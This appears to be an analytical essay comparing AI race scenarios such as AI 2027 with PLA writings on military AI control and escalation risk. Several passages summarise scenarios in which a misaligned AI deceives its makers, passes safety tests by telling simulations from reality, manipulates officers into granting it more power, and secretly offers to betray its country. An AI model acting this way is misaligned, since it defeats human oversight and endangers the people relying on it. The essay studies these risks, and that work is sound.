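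A stray drone would be an easier case, because its operators usually know within minutes that it is off course. They would then have to tell a rival that a secret weapon had malfunctioned, and someone on the other side would have to pass the message to a person with the authority to hold fire. In the PLA, the chief of the Joint Staff Department would be an obvious choice, but that post was vacant when Lim published his essay in August.

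## Race scenarios compared with the Chinese record

In AI 2027, the best-known scenario of an AI race, the Chinese leader contacts Washington about AI that might escape control, and the American president turns him down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025 as their best guess at how AI could develop. It proceeds month by month, with invented companies and two endings. DeepCent, the Chinese company, trails its American rival OpenBrain by a few months.

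### A leader who wants to stop

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using a model that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. Chinese researchers have given their leader evidence of misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and he is "genuinely scared". He also fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government. He offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development, but OpenBrain's managers ask the US president why he should stop when he is winning. In 2028 OpenBrain's AI convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, so they put aside their discomfort and take humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

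The slowdown ending is harder on China. OpenBrain gives up part of its lead to build models its researchers can understand. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. The party's leaders succumb to "wishful thinking" and order a quick fix, which fails. By June 2028 the AI is part of the Chinese military and has produced so much evidence of its trustworthiness that the leaders trust it. American diplomats propose a series of tests, and the Chinese have older models run them. The AI passes, and a month later it secretly offers to betray China to the American AI in return for resources in space.

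China's leaders are therefore frightened in one ending and gullible in the other, but not indifferent in either. In the summary accompanying AI 2027, it is the US government that decides to deploy AI aggressively throughout its military.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, is much more hostile to Beijing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991. He fears that China will steal American models, and adds that it could then move faster if it were willing to be less cautious than the United States, though he doesn't say that it would be. He does predict that the United States would almost certainly race "no holds barred" if its lead were only two months.

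His main fear about a Chinese robot army is that it would obey too well. A dictator whose soldiers and police were machines would no longer have to worry about coups or revolts. Better control of AI would make this danger worse, so the warnings in PLA Daily about weapons escaping human control don't address it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) blames competition between militaries and doesn't single out China. In its fictional account of a war, commanders on all sides have insisted for years on keeping a human in the loop. They would prefer less automation, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back, so they gradually give automated systems the power to retaliate. One system then falsely detects an attack. These commanders would have written the same articles as the PLA, so the PLA's articles can't show that the scenario is wrong.

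### What American officials alleged

In November 2019, Mark Esper, then US secretary of defense, warned a conference on AI that the PLA was "moving aggressively" to deploy autonomous vehicles and that China was investing in cheap, long-range autonomous submarines (*Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). He also warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes.

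An advertisement doesn't show that a drone works as promised, or that the PLA uses it that way. Esper mentioned the advertising just after discussing Chinese drone exports to the Middle East. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that he left out American caution about such exports, which had helped create the demand China was meeting. He accused China of haste and of using AI for repression, but did not claim that the PLA ignored the risk of losing control.

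The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress established, came closer to that claim in its final report of 2021. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* reported "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing autonomous weapons responsibly and using them lawfully. According to Army Times, the commission used stronger language, saying that Russia and China had used unreliable autonomous weapons and were "unlikely to adhere to the same ethical and legal standards" as the United States.

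The PLA does not publish such procedures, so the commissioners could fairly report "little evidence" of them whether or not they existed. The allegation about unreliable weapons is more serious, but the newspaper's account applies it to Russia and China together and names no Chinese weapon. A year earlier, Kania had found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an AI weapon.

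A reader could take any of four claims about the PLA from these texts, and they need different evidence.

| Claim about the PLA | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| It doesn't know about control risks | None of the five |
| It knows but doesn't care | NSCAI comes closest |
| It is concerned but would deploy under pressure | AI 2027, about both countries; Hendrycks and colleagues, about militaries in general; Situational Awareness, most explicitly about the United States |
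| It would let machines decide to kill or to use nuclear weapons | AI 2027, about killing, for both countries; Esper hints at it for exported drones; NSCAI is unsure about nuclear weapons |

### Does the PLA know?

The easiest claim to reject is that the PLA is unaware of the risk of losing control of AI. By early 2025, PLA authors had described weapons that don't follow commands, crises that move too fast for political leaders, people who rely too much on software, and, in Rong and Hu's article, an AI that humans can't supervise.

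But the PLA could still be unaware of the failure that ruins China in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where the leaders trust an AI that is only pretending to share their goals. Suppose the PLA tests a planning program in 1,000 simulated landings, and the program behaves well in all of them because it can tell a simulation from a war. The engineers would learn nothing about what it would do in a real landing, and another 1,000 simulations wouldn't help.

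Chinese engineers have written mostly about unintentional errors by AI systems, which more testing reveals. The PLA Daily article on sycophancy comes closer to the scenario because it warns of implicit deception. But a sycophantic model gives a general the answer he wants, whereas the AI in the scenario hides its own plan from him.

The PLA might learn of this problem from others. In the race ending, safety researchers take their evidence to China's leader, and real Chinese civilians such as Zeng Yi have discussed superintelligence in more depth than the PLA has. Open sources don't show whether anyone passes such evidence on to the people who buy command software.

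### Does it care?

Even a ruthless army cares about some kinds of control. A drone swarm might have one fault that occasionally sends drones back to attack the truck that launched them, and another that makes them attack fishing boats. Any commander will insist that engineers repair the first fault, because it kills his own soldiers. He will insist on repairing the second only if he cares about the fishermen, obeys the law or worries about what their government will do.

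Most of the technical complaints in CSET's survey of obstacles are about problems like the truck. Unsurprisingly, they show that PLA engineers want weapons that work. Some authors did worry about civilians and accidental war, but the PLA has a selfish reason to prevent an accidental war because it would be hurt too.

The claim that the PLA is indifferent to AI faults is therefore wrong about faults that would harm the PLA itself, but it is harder to reject for faults that would harm other people. The PLA has paid for research on testing AI, but the contracts were cheap, and CSET's studies of PLA purchases document no case in which the PLA gave up an effective weapon because nobody could control it.

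An army might also care enough about control to delay a drone by six months for testing, but not by three years. In AI 2027, a country that acts cautiously could lose its lead in the most powerful technology ever built. The PLA is not known to have given up anything comparable for the sake of control.

### What would it do under pressure?

Hendrycks and colleagues use a hypothetical choice to explain why a leader might risk losing control of AI. If his army makes its weapons more autonomous, there is a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could end in human extinction. If it holds back, there is a 99% chance of losing a war. They think a leader who sees the war as a struggle for survival may rationally choose the more autonomous weapons.

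The choice depends on how much worse he thinks extinction is than defeat. Suppose autonomy would remove all danger of losing the war. If he considers extinction five times as bad as defeat, the 10% risk counts as half a defeat and holding back counts as 0.99 of one, so he will automate. If he considers extinction twenty times as bad, the risk counts as two defeats, and he will hold back. The break-even ratio is 9.9. A party leader who expects a lost war to end his party's rule, and perhaps his life, could easily put the ratio below that.

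If both sides reason this way, neither may gain anything. Suppose each has an even chance of winning with the old weapons and still has an even chance after both automate. If each army's systems carry an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is 19%. NSCAI describes a similar prisoner's dilemma for nuclear command systems. Each country has less reason to build a risky system if it is confident that the others aren't building one.

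This logic depends on a fear that appears in Chinese texts. Liu Guozhi warned about being disrupted, and Rong and Hu warned about a surprise attack and expected states to use immature weapons. "Concerned, but would deploy under pressure" is therefore the best supported of the four claims, though the evidence is what people wrote rather than anything the PLA has done in a crisis.

A leader's choice also depends on how far behind China is. If autonomy would lower the chance of defeat only from 99% to 90%, accepting a 10% risk of extinction makes sense only if he thinks extinction is less bad than defeat. A country that is hopelessly behind has little reason to gamble on unsafe AI and good reason to ask for a pause, as China's leader does in the race ending. China's real appeals to major powers not to seek absolute military advantage fit this pattern. But most Chinese experts think China is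 behind, so whether it would want the same thing if it were ahead can't be inferred from them.

### Which decisions would machines make?

The claim that the PLA would let machines kill is partly true. Yuan Yun and his co-authors wanted AI to choose targets and fire in tactical combat, and China's definition of unacceptable weapons doesn't rule that out. But this isn't unusual, since American Aegis ships can already fire by themselves.

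The nuclear claim is much weaker. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's misaligned AI warns of a Chinese "AI-assisted nuclear first strike" to frighten American officers into giving it more power. Quoting that warning as a forecast about China is therefore a mistake.

In 2021, NSCAI was unsure whether China shared American worries about machines that could launch nuclear weapons, and recommended asking Beijing to commit publicly that only humans would authorize their use. Xi made such a commitment in Lima in 2024. The commissioners had said that such promises would be impossible to verify but could still reduce the fear that leads countries to build these machines. They were less hopeful about commitments in general. According to *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), they expected those of Russia or China to be "empty ones".

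In a footnote, the commissioners mention that a leader may trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, a reason to automate that no treaty would remove. This could apply to Xi, whose purges began with the Rocket Force. Such a machine would carry out his order rather than decide for him. Replacing disloyal officers at the end of the chain could even tighten his control, but it would also remove the last people who might question a mistaken order. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. Xi could remove officers like Petrov from the launch system and still keep the promise he made in Lima, as long as he gave the order himself.

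### How much a warning is worth

An invented example illustrates how much published warnings should change a reader's view of an army. Imagine 50 cautious armies and 50 reckless ones. Cautious armies, unlike reckless ones, will give up a military advantage if they can't control the weapon that provides it. Suppose 90% of the cautious armies and 70% of the reckless ones publish general warnings about AI, since warnings take little effort and look responsible. Then 45 cautious armies and 35 reckless ones publish them. If all we know about an army is that it publishes warnings, the chance that it is cautious rises from 50% to about 56%.

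The army's technical admissions to domestic readers might be better evidence, because they embarrass the army and do not impress foreigners. But their value as evidence depends largely on what the army admits. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What the army prints | Probability if cautious | Probability if reckless | Chance that it is cautious, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings about AI | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
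| Admissions that its people may be unable to control a weapon | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Complaints that gunnery data are still on paper | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |

A reckless army would have almost as much reason as a cautious one to publish the complaint about paper records, because both want accurate guns. Much of the Chinese technical literature consists of similar complaints. A reader who weighed every engineering complaint as heavily as a real admission about control would become far too confident.

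Counting each article as new evidence would also be a mistake. If ten general warnings were independent, they would raise the chance from 50% to 92%. But if the editors of PLA Daily have decided that articles on AI in command should affirm the commander's authority, the tenth article adds almost nothing to the first. Lim's count of 153 such articles in 2025 shows that the rule is well established in the newspaper, not that 153 officers each reached the conclusion alone.

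A bigger problem with sorting armies into cautious and reckless ones is that it leaves out armies that sincerely worry about control but would give in under pressure. In peacetime, these armies would write exactly what cautious armies write. If all three kinds start out equally likely, technical admissions about control raise the probability of a cautious army and of a worried army that would give in from 33% to 43% each, and lower the probability of a reckless army to 14%. Chinese warnings are therefore evidence against the view that the generals are careless, but they slightly support the scenario Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

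### Why the scenarios could still be right

In AI 2027, China's top leader and a few people around him make the decisions. The articles don't bind them, and a professor at the National Defense University can't commit them to anything. In a crisis, Xi could quickly override positions that PLA Daily has published over twenty years.

Most of the published objections would also disappear as AI improved. Suppose a planning program fails in 30% of exercises this year, 5% in two years and almost never in four. An engineer who opposed it because it was unreliable would have no reason left to object. If the program was misaligned, his tests would not have shown it, because they measured only how well it did its job. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders are wary of their AI at first but come to trust it in the same way, because its work is excellent.

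Writing about unreliable weapons may therefore provide little protection against a very reliable weapon with the wrong goals. It could even speed up deployment, because an army that has said for years that it will rely on AI once AI works may see no remaining objection to a program that works. Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers paid little attention to AI acting beyond human control, so few of them have published a reason to keep worrying once AI is reliable.

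### Why the Chinese record still counts against them

The Chinese warnings predate the race scenarios. Writers in the party journal *Qiushi* and in PLA Daily were arguing for limits on autonomous weapons in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so they could not have been responding to AI 2027 or trying to reassure its readers. Different authors returned to the subject over the next seven years, mostly in Chinese and often for specialists. Even NSCAI, which doubted Chinese procedures, noted that Chinese experts had participated actively in several unofficial talks with Americans about military AI safety.

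Some of the objections in the Chinese military writings would still apply if the technology improved, including the arguments that AI can't take responsibility and that strategic decisions belong to humans however good AI becomes. The party would also still be reluctant to share command.

Teaching can also slow a change of policy, even if it can't prevent one. An officer who has learned for ten years that he answers for every strike may hesitate when headquarters tells him to stop checking them, perhaps because he fears being blamed anyway. In the race ending, both armies overcome such habits within months. That is possible in a panic, but armies usually need years to absorb new equipment. AI 2027's entry for late 2026 describes bureaucracy and procurement slowing the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and the PLA has a large bureaucracy too.

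The scenario's premises about China look shakier than its psychology. In the scenario, China's leader commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026 and begins to nationalize AI research. A few months before that date, Kyle Chan found little sign of a race to AGI in Chinese policy documents. The scenario also gives DeepCent half as much computing power as OpenBrain by August 2027, whereas Lin Junyang, formerly of Alibaba, estimated that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much as Chinese ones in early 2026. If he was right, China might not have an AI capable enough to be given control of an army by the date the scenario assumes.

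But this only makes the danger less immediate. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought events could unfold up to about five times faster or slower than in their scenario. In that scenario, China closes part of the gap by stealing an American model. A theft could give the PLA a system it had no experience supervising, and the PLA would be in a hurry to use it because the advantage would be temporary.

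### The same test for the Pentagon

American officials also combine caution with haste. In his speech, Esper promised that the United States would lead the world in military ethics, and he called principles for AI a subject "we cannot afford to get wrong." He also compared AI to the space race, insisted on beating China and Russia, and complained that the Pentagon's purchasing culture was too averse to risk. A Chinese analyst could quote the speech selectively to show that Americans are either careful or reckless.

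Esper illustrated human control with a tank. The AI scans the horizon, distinguishes a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle within milliseconds and turns the gun towards the most urgent threat, and a man decides whether to pull the trigger. This arrangement has the same weakness as the PLA's promise that the commander will make the final decision. A frightened gunner has a second or two to disagree with the software once the gun is pointing at a target, and he sees the battlefield mostly through the software's sensors.

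Klare writes that NSCAI's task was to find ways to integrate AI rapidly into American military operations. But the commissioners warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. They opposed a global ban on these weapons and accepted them as lawful if they had been properly tested and a human commander or operator had authorized their use. NSCAI wanted states to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like the Chinese term "human control", this phrase leaves unclear whether a person must approve each shot.

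The United States does have one real advantage in that it publishes more of its rules. The Pentagon has a public directive on autonomous weapons, so members of Congress and foreign governments can read it and ask whether commanders follow it. In 2020 the PLA had no public policy on testing AI weapons. But published rules, like other published expressions of caution, may not be followed. NSCAI's judgment that American procedures were "capable of ensuring" safe weapons was an endorsement of the procedures, which a commander in a hurry can still ignore.

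Some Americans are franker about this risk than anyone in PLA Daily. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, who predicted that the American national security establishment would on a number of occasions "lose control of what it creates". Few people would take his prediction as evidence that the Pentagon will delay deploying a useful weapon until it is safe.

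The US government's break with Anthropic in 2026 is a rare public example of how a government responds when a safeguard restricts what it can do. Officials may have objected to a supplier setting any limits at all, so the break doesn't prove that the Pentagon wanted to build fully autonomous weapons with the company's model. No similar dispute between the PLA and a Chinese company has become public. But a Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the army publicly, so the lack of a known dispute is weak evidence about what the PLA asks its suppliers to do.
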